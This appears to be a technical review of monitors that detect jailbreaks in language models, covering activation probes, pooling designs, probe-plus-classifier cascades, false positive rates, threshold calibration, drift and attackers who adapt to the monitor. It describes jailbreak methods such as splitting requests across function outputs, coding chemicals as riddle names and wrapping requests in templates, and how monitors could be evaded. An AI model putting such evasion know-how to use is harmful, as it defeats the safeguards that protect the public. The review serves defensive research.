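The probe flagged harmless science requests more often than the text classifiers did. Their refusal rates on WildChat were equal, but general chatbot traffic probably contains few questions that resemble weapons research, so the probe could match the classifiers there and still wrongly refuse more chemists and biologists. Some of its success against attacks may therefore come from being stricter about the whole subject.

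The scoring method could also have made all three monitors look better than they are. A separate model judged how harmful the complete response was, but an attack counted as stopped if the monitor raised an alarm at any token, even if much of the harmful content had reached the user by then. The team acknowledges that the attack success rates may be too low for this reason. The exchanges were also cut to at most 20,000 tokens, and the attackers had not designed them to defeat this probe.

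Averaging the probe's logit with Haiku 4.5's let substantially fewer attacks through than either monitor alone. Averaging the logits of the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair costs more to run. The probe probably helped more because its scores were less correlated with Haiku 4.5's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, so one monitor was more likely to catch what the other missed. The team chose each pair's weights using the test exchanges, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights were close to the best for the probe and Haiku 4.5.

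The same experiment would be a good test for signals of weakened safety training. Researchers could combine such a signal with a probe and a text classifier, keep the refusal rate fixed, and check whether fewer jailbreaks got through. A signal that was mediocre alone could still be useful if its errors differed enough from those of the probe and classifier.

### Finding a short request in a very long prompt

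Averaging over a whole text works badly when the harmful part is small. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of them only on short prompts, then tested them on much longer ones, made by surrounding a request with the code of whole software projects. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

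Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average score is 0.1. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens matter. A small network first transforms the activations. The probe then calculates two numbers for each token, a value (how harmful it looks) and a weight (how much it should count):

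score = sum of (weight × value) ÷ sum of weights

The probe repeats this with several sets of learned weights and values, called heads, and adds up their scores. But a long enough prompt still dilutes the harmful tokens, despite the weighting. If each of the 100 harmful tokens counts 148 times as much as an ordinary one, together they have 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 1.5% in a prompt of a million.

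The design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax uses only the highest token value in each head, so adding harmless text cannot dilute it. The risk of a false alarm still grows with length, because each extra token might have a high value by accident.

The rolling-mean attention probe calculates the attention-weighted average within every run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. A harmful passage therefore has to score highly over several tokens, but text outside the window has no effect. This is similar to Anthropic's method, in which one high running average is enough to trigger a flag.

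| Probe | How it combines token scores | Long attack prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average over all tokens | 99.13% |
| Attention | Weighted average over all tokens | 87.88% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Weighted average over all tokens | 1.34% |
| Rolling-mean attention | Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.03% |
| MultiMax | Highest single token in each head | 0.4% |

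The figures mostly fit the arithmetic. The paper says at one point that attention probes flag too much on long prompts, but in its main results the ordinary attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. MultiMax caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.23% for the rolling-mean probe, which the team chose for further work.

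Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, so the design could handle them. But it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for a million tokens are too large to fit in the training chips' memory. Ordinary attention probes did very well on public datasets where the training and test prompts were similar. The more elaborate designs are therefore most useful when real prompts differ from the training examples, as they usually do for an operator, especially when someone is attacking the system.

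The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better designs. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 variations. Of the two programs the team selected, one was almost exactly a MultiMax probe, and the other was similar but had complicated extra components. This is some evidence that taking a maximum solves a general problem and was not just a lucky choice.

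How these probes compare with text classifiers depends on which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues calculated a weighted error rate across nine test sets, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as much as a missed attack. The rolling-mean probe scored 2.64%, better than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.71%) but slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%). The paper states that another version of the probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results that version scored 2.50%, behind Flash and Pro. The uncertainty is large, so it is fair to call the probes and the language models comparable. These language models were also following written instructions, whereas Anthropic had fine-tuned its text classifiers for the task.

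The Gemini study tested probes only on user inputs and left probes on model outputs to future work. An input probe can detect that a user wants help with a cyberattack, but not whether the model gave it. It would treat the refused request and the successful jailbreak in the four-case table the same way.

### Why the last prompt token is a poor place to look

Many probes read only the activations at the last token of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested how well this works when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other text. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, in which a detector at the last prompt token turns on a component that produces refusals. Doda trained them on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, with and without standard jailbreak templates. A "trajectory" method, explained below, used all the tokens of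 the user's message.

| Model | Plain requests caught, last token | Same requests in templates, last token | Same requests in templates, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% |

The templates changed the activations at the last token enough that the probe missed the request, which was still in the prompt. Lowering the threshold would not be a good solution, because the probes already flagged between 23% and 36% of the harmless questions in XSTest, the test set of questions that resemble unsafe ones.

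A larger probe did not help much either. SafeSwitch probes first compress the activations into 64 numbers, so they can respond to only 64 independent directions. When Doda increased the number to 1,024, detection of the wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

Doda also found that the directions available to the original probes captured 2.4% to 3.5% of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% of the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, 64 random directions would capture about 1.6% on average. The probes could therefore detect almost nothing of what distinguished the jailbreaks they missed. They had learned to recognise plain harmful requests, and caught jailbreaks mainly when the activations resembled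 those of such requests.

Doda also ran the same probes at earlier tokens. Doda could locate the original request inside 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and in every one the probe gave a high score somewhere in that request. This is only weak evidence that the harm was detectable there, because when Doda took the highest score over all tokens, the probes flagged 100% of the harmless XSTest questions as well as 100% of the jailbreaks.

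MultiMax and SALO also look for the strongest signal, but they succeeded, probably because of how they were trained. They learned from all the tokens in a prompt, including many harmless ones. Doda's probes learned only from last tokens, so nothing in their training discouraged them from giving high scores to other tokens.

Doda's trajectory method considers how the activations change from token to token. It uses hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as movement between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical activations. Doda fitted one such model to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, with two states each. The score for a new prompt is a likelihood ratio:

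score = (log p(activations, harmful model) − log p(activations, harmless model)) ÷ number of tokens

The trajectory method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3. It also flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest questions, fewer than the last-token probes did. These are strong results for a method trained without jailbreaks, but the harmless test questions were not inside jailbreak templates, so a score that responded to the templates themselves could have done just as well. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show whether this was the case. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for use, and leaves jailbreaks of controlled length for future work.

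#### Reading the response as well

Some prompts show little sign of harm until the model acts on them, so better use of the prompt cannot solve every timing problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that split a request into pieces, scatter them through a long program as text returned by different functions, and ask the model to join the pieces and answer. A classifier given only the prompt may miss the request, but once the model starts responding, it often puts the pieces together in a recognisable form.

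Classifying the response alone is not enough either. In another attack, the user sets a riddle in which poetic names stand for chemicals, and the model answers using those names. The answer looks harmless to a classifier without the riddle as input. A probe has an advantage because attention carries information from the prompt into the activations of every response token. If the model has to decode the names to answer usefully, the probe may be able to use some of that information.

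Scoring during generation could also help detect attacks such as PAIR, for which Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returned only in the response. Averaging scores over several tokens reduces false alarms but slightly delays real ones, because a running average takes a few tokens to rise.

An attention probe can also work during generation. Its score is one sum divided by another, so the software can add each new token's contribution to both sums without reprocessing earlier tokens. Kramár and colleagues give an efficient procedure for this, but their tests cover only prompts.

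### How many harmful examples a probe needs

TuCo needs no labelled examples, and Weight Watch needs only ordinary conversations. But a probe needs positive examples, meaning examples of what it is supposed to detect, and these may be scarce when a new kind of harm first appears. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes with one to ten positive examples. Their tasks were recognising spam emails and dishonest answers, so the results apply only indirectly to harmful requests.

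They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on the same few positives and many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). Averaged over the five best probe designs, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC almost disappeared, as one would expect if extra negatives mainly compensate for a shortage of positives.

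This is useful for operators, who have plenty of harmless traffic, but a probe trained this way may fit that traffic too closely. When the researchers tested the email probes on spam text messages, the extra negatives slightly raised the AUC but lowered recall by 3.1 points. Someone inventing a new jailbreak deliberately creates a similar mismatch between the training data and the text the probe is applied to.

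Doubling the number of positive examples with synthetic spam written by a language model improved recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Using synthetic spam to increase the number of positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the model that wrote it. Larger models tended to need fewer positives, though not consistently.

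These experiments do not fully support the word "reliable" in the title. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim removed examples that the model had misclassified. They also measured recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which is far too high for a monitor that blocks responses in a popular service. The results make it plausible that an operator could build a rough probe within hours of discovering a new attack. Such a probe could be good enough to select exchanges for a closer check, but there is no evidence yet that it could be used alone to choose which ones to block.

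### Using a probe to decide what to check

Cunningham and colleagues use their probe to select exchanges in this way. In the cascade they built for production, the probe scores every exchange as the model generates the response. If its score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

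If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. If the classifier instead gives it −4, a stronger indication that the exchange is harmless, the final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15. With a refusal threshold of 0 (also invented), the system would refuse in the first case and let the response continue in the second. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but only if its score is negative enough.

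It makes sense to keep the probe's score after the first stage because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The classifier may have missed something in the text that was clear in the activations. A simpler cascade would discard the probe's score and use only the classifier's score for the final decision.

The first threshold can be low because exceeding it triggers a second check rather than a refusal. In a trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, while the whole system refused only 0.05%. The second check makes the probe's tendency to flag harmless science questions less of a problem, as long as the text classifier can recognise them as harmless.

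The cascade misses any jailbreak that the probe does not pass on to the second stage. If the probe passes on 95% of successful jailbreaks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to pass on nearly all attacks, even when that means the second stage checks many harmless exchanges. For an earlier cascade, which used a small text classifier instead of a probe, the team chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of its recorded attacks.

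Kramár and colleagues tested a different arrangement with two thresholds. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. A language model classifies the rest without using the probe's score. With Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying about 8% of cases, this arrangement had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It avoids running the language model on obvious attacks, but nothing corrects the probe when it is confidently wrong. In Anthropic's system, the text classifier contributes to every decision to refuse, which is safer when the probe has a known weakness, such as science questions.

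Either cascade could include a measure of weakened safety training at the first stage. The measure would have to escalate some jailbreaks that the probe misses, but it would not have to be accurate enough to block anyone. Simply adding it as another reason to escalate would also send more harmless role-play and emotional conversations to the text classifier.

### Which companies use probes

Google has confirmed that it uses probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment, but they do not specify which of the designs Google chose.

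Anthropic built its probe-first cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on that model's live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a "shadow deployment", in which a new system processes real traffic alongside the existing one. Anthropic's more recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, is less specific about the technology. It describes the safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks on Fable 5.1 as "classifiers", which could mean probes, models that read text, or a combination. It also says that Fable 5.1 kept the biological safeguards of Fable 5. Given the results on Sonnet 4.5, it is reasonable to guess that the safeguards include a probe, but the description does not establish this.

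OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's internal traffic for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. The later layers are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, and people respond to the findings. This system is a cascade like the others, but it targets misconduct by the model rather than users seeking harmful help.

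Interest in this second use is growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason why Anthropic needs to improve and deploy monitors that read activations. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. The update, published on December 3, also reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. These tools differ from the probes in Anthropic's cascade, which give a score for one kind of harm that developers chose in advance.

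## False positives: which harmless inputs are flagged, and how often

Because jailbreaks are rare in ordinary use, a monitor can catch most of them and still have nearly all of its flags be false positives. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones.

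share of flags that are correct = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, 8% of flags would be correct at a 1% false positive rate, instead of 0.9%.

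Premise 3 is that harmless use seldom lowers the influence of post-training. For a monitor to be useful, "seldom" has to mean much less than one exchange in a hundred. In the example, if one harmless exchange in a hundred gives a reading as low as a jailbreak's, false flags will outnumber true ones by about 111 to 1.

### Why a high AUC is not enough

AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Two invented monitors show why this matters. The first scores 1% of harmless exchanges above every jailbreak and the other 99% below every jailbreak. Its AUC is 0.99, but at any false positive rate below 1% it catches no jailbreaks. The second scores 90% of jailbreaks above every harmless exchange and the other 10% below every harmless exchange. Its AUC is only 0.90, but it catches 90% of jailbreaks with no false positives.

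*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a real monitor that resembles the first. The monitor read the activations of an agent, a model that uses tools, and predicted whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent made an unsafe attempt.

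The test set a demanding standard for false alarms. The agent attempted each task ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. The test also had slightly fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao had set as a minimum, and it involved hijacked agents, which differ from chat jailbreaks. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with visible information had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and caught 64.2% and 71.9% of cases at the 5% setting. Across these tests, a monitor with an AUC above 0.9 could catch most cases or none.

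AUC also depends on which harmless inputs researchers choose for the comparison. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) converted activations from a middle layer into a provisional prediction of the next token, and measured how uncertain that prediction was at each position in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, uncertainty fell at a larger share of steps in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. Used as a score, this share had an average AUC of 0.941 in both models against ordinary harmless prompts. Against harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones, the AUC was about 0.35, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

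Nikolenko and colleagues argue that this would not raise false positives in typical use, where most harmless prompts are routine. That depends on how common look-alikes are. If they made up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall AUC would be 0.99 × 0.941 + 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.935, almost unchanged from 0.941. But every million harmless exchanges would include 10,000 look-alikes, many of which would score higher than real attacks.

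The study used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and the Llama model it tested was a base model with no safety training to weaken. The score therefore seems to respond to how a prompt is written, and some measures of weakened safety training could have the same problem.

### Harmless inputs that could resemble weakened training

Several ordinary uses of a chatbot differ from the conversations that developers typically use in post-training. The table separates researchers' measurements from reasonable guesses.

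| Harmless input | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted web text | TuCo is lower on extracts from web pages than on chat | A chat message that contains a pasted article also has a low TuCo |
| Rare languages | In most tested models, harmful requests have a lower TuCo in Swahili or Malayalam than in English | Harmless requests in these languages have a low TuCo too |
| Fiction and role-play | Playing a character moves a model away from its default on the assistant axis | Role-play lowers TuCo |
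| Emotional or philosophical conversation | Therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI move a model away from its default on the assistant axis | These conversations lower TuCo |

The guess about pasted text is the least certain of these. Nuti and colleagues measured TuCo on web extracts by themselves, but a user who pastes in an article normally adds a question, and the software then adds its formatting. Because TuCo uses only the last token, its value could be close to that for an ordinary chat message. The comparison also did not include jailbreaks, so a threshold low enough to pass most web text might still catch some attacks.

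Rare languages are more likely to cause false positives. Nuti and colleagues explain the low readings by suggesting that the model relies more on pre-training when fine-tuning included little of a language, and this should apply equally to a harmless request for a recipe. An overall false positive rate could hide the problem. If 0.5% of harmless traffic were in such languages and the monitor flagged all of it, the overall rate would rise by only half a percentage point, but people who write in those languages could not use the service. Gao notes that an operator can instead limit the false positive rate for the worst-affected group, although this requires enough examples from each group.

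Role-play almost unavoidably produces low readings on the assistant axis, because role-played characters define the low end. The published results for emotional and philosophical conversations give average movement along the axis, not the share of conversations that would cross an alarm threshold.

No published study appears to give TuCo's false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Nuti and colleagues report AUCs instead, and their tests do not cover role-play or emotional conversation. Premise 3 is therefore untested for TuCo. The available evidence on the assistant axis is against the premise.

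### Refusals on Anthropic's live traffic

The best figures from real use are for monitors that look for harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues give rates for four of their own systems and quote a refusal rate of 0.38% from Anthropic's original 2025 report on Constitutional Classifiers, its text classifiers for detecting jailbreaks.

| System | Traffic refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|
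| Original system, 2025 report | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Separate input and output classifiers, new version | 0.073% | 730 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 360 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 0.050% | 500 |

The cascade that starts with a probe refused about 40% more traffic than the cascade of text classifiers, but the comparison is inexact because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times and so received different traffic. The 0.050% figure also comes from a shadow deployment, so it measures what the system would have refused. It is safer to conclude that all three newer designs refused about one exchange in 2,000 or fewer than to rank them.

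These rates include correct refusals. In the opening example, if a system refused 500 exchanges in a million and 90 of those refusals were correct, the other 410 were mistakes, and the false positive rate was 0.041%. Cunningham and colleagues sometimes call the refusal rate a false positive rate, which is a good approximation only if nearly all refusals are mistakes. The refusal rate also limits how many harmful exchanges a system can have stopped, in this example to 500 in a million.

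The systems also screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary conversations resemble. A measure of weakened safety training would cover every kind of harmful request that a model should refuse. It would have to classify many more borderline cases, so a rate of 0.05% would probably be harder to achieve.

### False positives in the Gemini study

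Kramár and colleagues report false positives separately for different kinds of harmless input, a breakdown that a single refusal rate doesn't provide. Their monitors are built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of harmless inputs flagged, and the last gives the percentage of long attack prompts missed.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts | Security questions | Security conversations | Long prompts | Long attacks missed |
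|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.09 | 19.67 | 0.7 | 6.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.71 | 13.11 | 0.2 | 13.42 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 5.37 | 6.56 | 1.72 | 4.76 |
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 0.7 | 6.71 | 11.48 | 1.23 | 3.03 |
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05 | 11.41 | 8.20 | 0.5 | 99.13 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01 | 16.78 | 75.41 | 13.55 | 1.73 |
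| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 4.70 | 3.28 | 7.76 | 0.4 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12 | 6.04 | 9.84 | 82.14 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax scoring | 1.88 | 17.45 | 70.49 | 43.97 | 0.0 |

All the monitors flagged between 0.1% and 2% of ordinary short prompts. They flagged a far larger share of harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a famous data breach or check code for weaknesses. The rolling-mean probe flagged these questions about 10 times as often as ordinary prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, flagged them nearly 50 times as often. Monitors that read text, like probes, can therefore wrongly flag harmless requests about dangerous subjects.

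Most of the security percentages are consistent with test sets of 149 questions and 61 conversations. For example, 6.71% is 10 out of 149. If those are the sizes, one more flagged conversation would raise a rate in the third column of figures by 1.6 percentage points, so small differences there mean little.

A low false positive rate does not make a monitor useful if it misses most attacks. On long prompts, the plain averaged probe flagged only 0.5% of harmless inputs but missed 99% of attacks. The two monitors that missed no long attacks flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless long prompts. The 20-head MultiMax probe had flagged only 1.12% of ordinary short prompts.

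The thresholds explain part of this, because the team chose them using short prompts, and a score based on the highest-scoring token tends to rise with length. The MultiMax results also varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

#### How the weighting affects the threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error:

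weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights

The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions and conversations. A false positive rate on ordinary traffic therefore counts ten times as much as an equal rate of missed attacks, while a false positive rate on harmless security questions and conversations counts less than half as much as an equal rate of missed attacks.

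Suppose a lower threshold would reduce misses on one attack set by 5 percentage points, which lowers the weighted sum by 5 × 5 = 25. If the change also flagged 1 percentage point more of ordinary traffic, it would add 50 to the sum, making the overall result worse. If it flagged 10 points more of the security questions instead, it would add only 20, and the team would accept the change under its method. That tradeoff may suit a general assistant, but not a product for security engineers.

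The tenfold weight applies to rates, not to individual exchanges. In the opening example, one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 exchanges, while one point of misses is a single harmful exchange. At that base rate, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, so the weighting penalizes false alarms less than it seems to.

The error rates in the main table depend partly on the weight chosen for missed attacks. With a weight of 1, the rolling-mean design's false positives fell from 0.7% to 0.21% on ordinary prompts and from 6.71% to 2.01% on security questions. Its misses rose from 8.58% to 16.71% on short attacks and from 3.03% to 9.96% on long ones.

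The individual rates are a better guide than the totals. The paper reports a total of 2.64% for the rolling-mean probe, but applying the published weights to the probe's nine published rates gives about 4.2%.

### Comparing rates from different test sets

Studies of jailbreak monitors measure false positives on very different collections of harmless text:

| Test set | What it contains | Share flagged or refused |
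|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Conversations with a public chatbot | 0.1% refused in Anthropic's tests, by choice of threshold |
| XSTest, harmless part | Questions that resemble unsafe ones | 10% for SALO, by choice of threshold; 23% to 36% for Doda's last-token probes |
| Gemini ordinary prompts | Coding prompts | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Gemini hard negatives, single questions | Harmless questions about computer security | 4.7% to 25.5% |

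The 0.1% rate for Anthropic's monitors and the 10% rate for SALO, the detector that searches a prompt for signs of refusal, don't show that the monitors are 100 times as accurate. The researchers chose both rates when they set their thresholds, then measured the share of attacks caught at those settings. The monitors also look for different things. A monitor for weapons research should ignore most of the questions in XSTest, while a general monitor for harmful requests has to judge all of them.

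The overall false positive rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of routine prompts and 10% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. If the look-alikes make up 0.5% of a general chatbot's harmless traffic, the overall rate is about 0.15%. If they make up 40% of the harmless traffic to a tool for security professionals, the rate is about 4%. Predicting the overall rate therefore requires knowing the mix as well as the rate for each type of prompt.

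Gemini's ordinary test prompts were all about coding, so they contain little of the fiction or emotional conversation that a measure of weakened training might wrongly flag.

Another problem with real traffic is that some of it is harmful. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) wanted harmless prompts from WildChat but found 54 jailbreaks in a sample of about 19,700. There may have been more, because the team checked only prompts that produced apparently toxic responses. If a researcher had assumed the sample was harmless, a perfect jailbreak detector would have appeared to have a false positive rate of at least 0.27%. At target rates of 0.1% or below, someone has to read the flagged examples before the measured rate can be trusted.

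### Calibration and drift

Setting a threshold for a very low false positive rate takes a lot of harmless examples. Gao uses a standard calculation. Suppose an operator collects m independent harmless exchanges and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false positive rate can exceed a target α only if none of the m exchanges came from the highest-scoring share α of all harmless traffic. The probability of this is (1 − α)^m, so to be 95% confident of meeting the target, the operator needs:

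(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

| Target false positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

These numbers are minimums, and meeting them does not guarantee that the monitor will catch anything at the resulting threshold. Several messages from one conversation are not independent examples. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% target, so the procedure set no threshold.

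The operator also has to decide what the rate counts. If a monitor makes n independent checks during a conversation, each with a false positive rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks give a 40% chance of at least one. Even at 0.05% per response, about 1% of conversations with 20 responses would have a false alarm. False alarms probably cluster in the same conversations, so the share of conversations affected would be smaller. But a service that advertises a low rate per response may still interrupt a noticeable share of its long conversations.

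A threshold calculated from a sample of traffic may not give the intended false-alarm rate if future traffic differs from that sample. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases.

Very low false positive targets are especially sensitive to changes in what users talk about. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve, and such a change raises all of them by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 10% false positives would then give about 22%, roughly double the target. A threshold set for 0.05% would give about 0.26%, more than five times the target. A new feature or a popular role-play trend could cause this kind of shift without any attack.

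Jailbreaks change over time too. Piet and colleagues combined about 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a text detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Lowering the detector's threshold to catch the new jailbreaks would also flag more harmless prompts.

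Retraining the detector each week worked better. The team used the current detector to label the new prompts, then trained the next version on those labels. This raised recall at a 0.1% false positive rate from 95.8% to 99.7%, as high as retraining with correct labels. But when the team started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

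The result may be better than a real service would get. About one prompt in six in the dataset was a jailbreak, so the detector had plenty of new examples to learn from. The team also used votes on a website that collected jailbreaks to simulate how most of those in the dataset spread. If only 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, false positives could easily outnumber jailbreaks in the self-labelled data, and the next detector would be trained to repeat those mistakes.

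For a monitor of internals, each update to the model is a further source of drift, even if users behave exactly as before.

### Blocking, escalating and logging

The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag blocks the response, each false positive means a user doesn't get an answer. In the opening example, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would block 111 harmless answers for every harmful one. At 0.05%, it would block between five and six. An operator might accept even the higher rate to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent a rude joke.

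Interventions that change the answer instead of refusing can also affect harmless prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used internal signals to choose layers for the model to skip. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, this stopped 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. If the 6% failure rate held across all traffic, the method would disrupt 60,000 of every million harmless exchanges.

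The first monitor can be much less precise if its flags only send exchanges to a second monitor. If the first flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly refuses 1% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.05%. Anthropic's cascade works at about this scale, with a probe that escalated 5.5% of traffic.

The most realistic use for a measure of weakened safety training is to pick out more exchanges for the second monitor to check. If it flagged a further 1% of traffic that the probe had passed, the second monitor would have about 18% more exchanges to check, but users would be wrongly denied an answer only when that monitor also made a mistake. Premise 3 could then be true in a much looser sense.

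Logging a flag for later review doesn't interrupt anyone, but it doesn't stop the harmful answer either. Piet and colleagues suggest this use for a second detector, which looks for new kinds of jailbreak. When a response seems harmful, the detector separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether those also get harmful answers. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output, with a false positive rate of 1%. The team thought the detector could be useful for alerting analysts, but that its false positive rate might be too high for automatic retraining.

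At that rate, analysts in the opening example would have to read about 10,000 harmless exchanges in every million. At two minutes each, this would take more than 300 hours. Reading them would also intrude on users' privacy, especially if the monitor were based on the assistant axis, because the conversations it flagged by mistake would include many of people discussing their emotional problems.

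## Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Premise 4 is that an attacker cannot easily obtain a harmful answer while the monitor's reading stays normal. Most detection rates so far come from attacks designed to defeat a model's refusals, not the monitor. Once a service uses a monitor, some attackers will try to get past both the refusals and the monitor, and their chances depend partly on what they know.

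### What an attacker may know

| What the attacker has | What it reveals | Who might be in this position |
|---|---|---|
| The model's replies | Whether the model answered or refused | A user of a service that logs flags silently |
| The replies, and knowledge of when a flag fires | Which wordings pass the monitor | A user of a service that blocks flagged responses |
| The weights and the monitor itself | The exact score for any input | Someone running an open model with a published monitor, or an insider |

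Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, use the common term "black-box" for an attacker who can query a model and see its text output but not its internals. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) makes a more relevant distinction between non-adaptive attackers, who keep whatever gets past the model's refusals, and adaptive attackers, who also query the monitor, or a stand-in for it, and favour attempts that evade it. Keeping a monitor secret therefore gives only partial protection, since an attacker can practise on a similar one.

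Silent logging avoids telling attackers which attempts the monitor caught, but it lets the harmful answer through.

### Why results on fixed attacks say little

A monitor of internals calculates its score from the model's activations, which depend on the text, so changing the text generally changes the score. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but premise 4 requires an abnormal reading for almost every sequence that gets a harmful answer, and researchers can test only a few thousand sequences.

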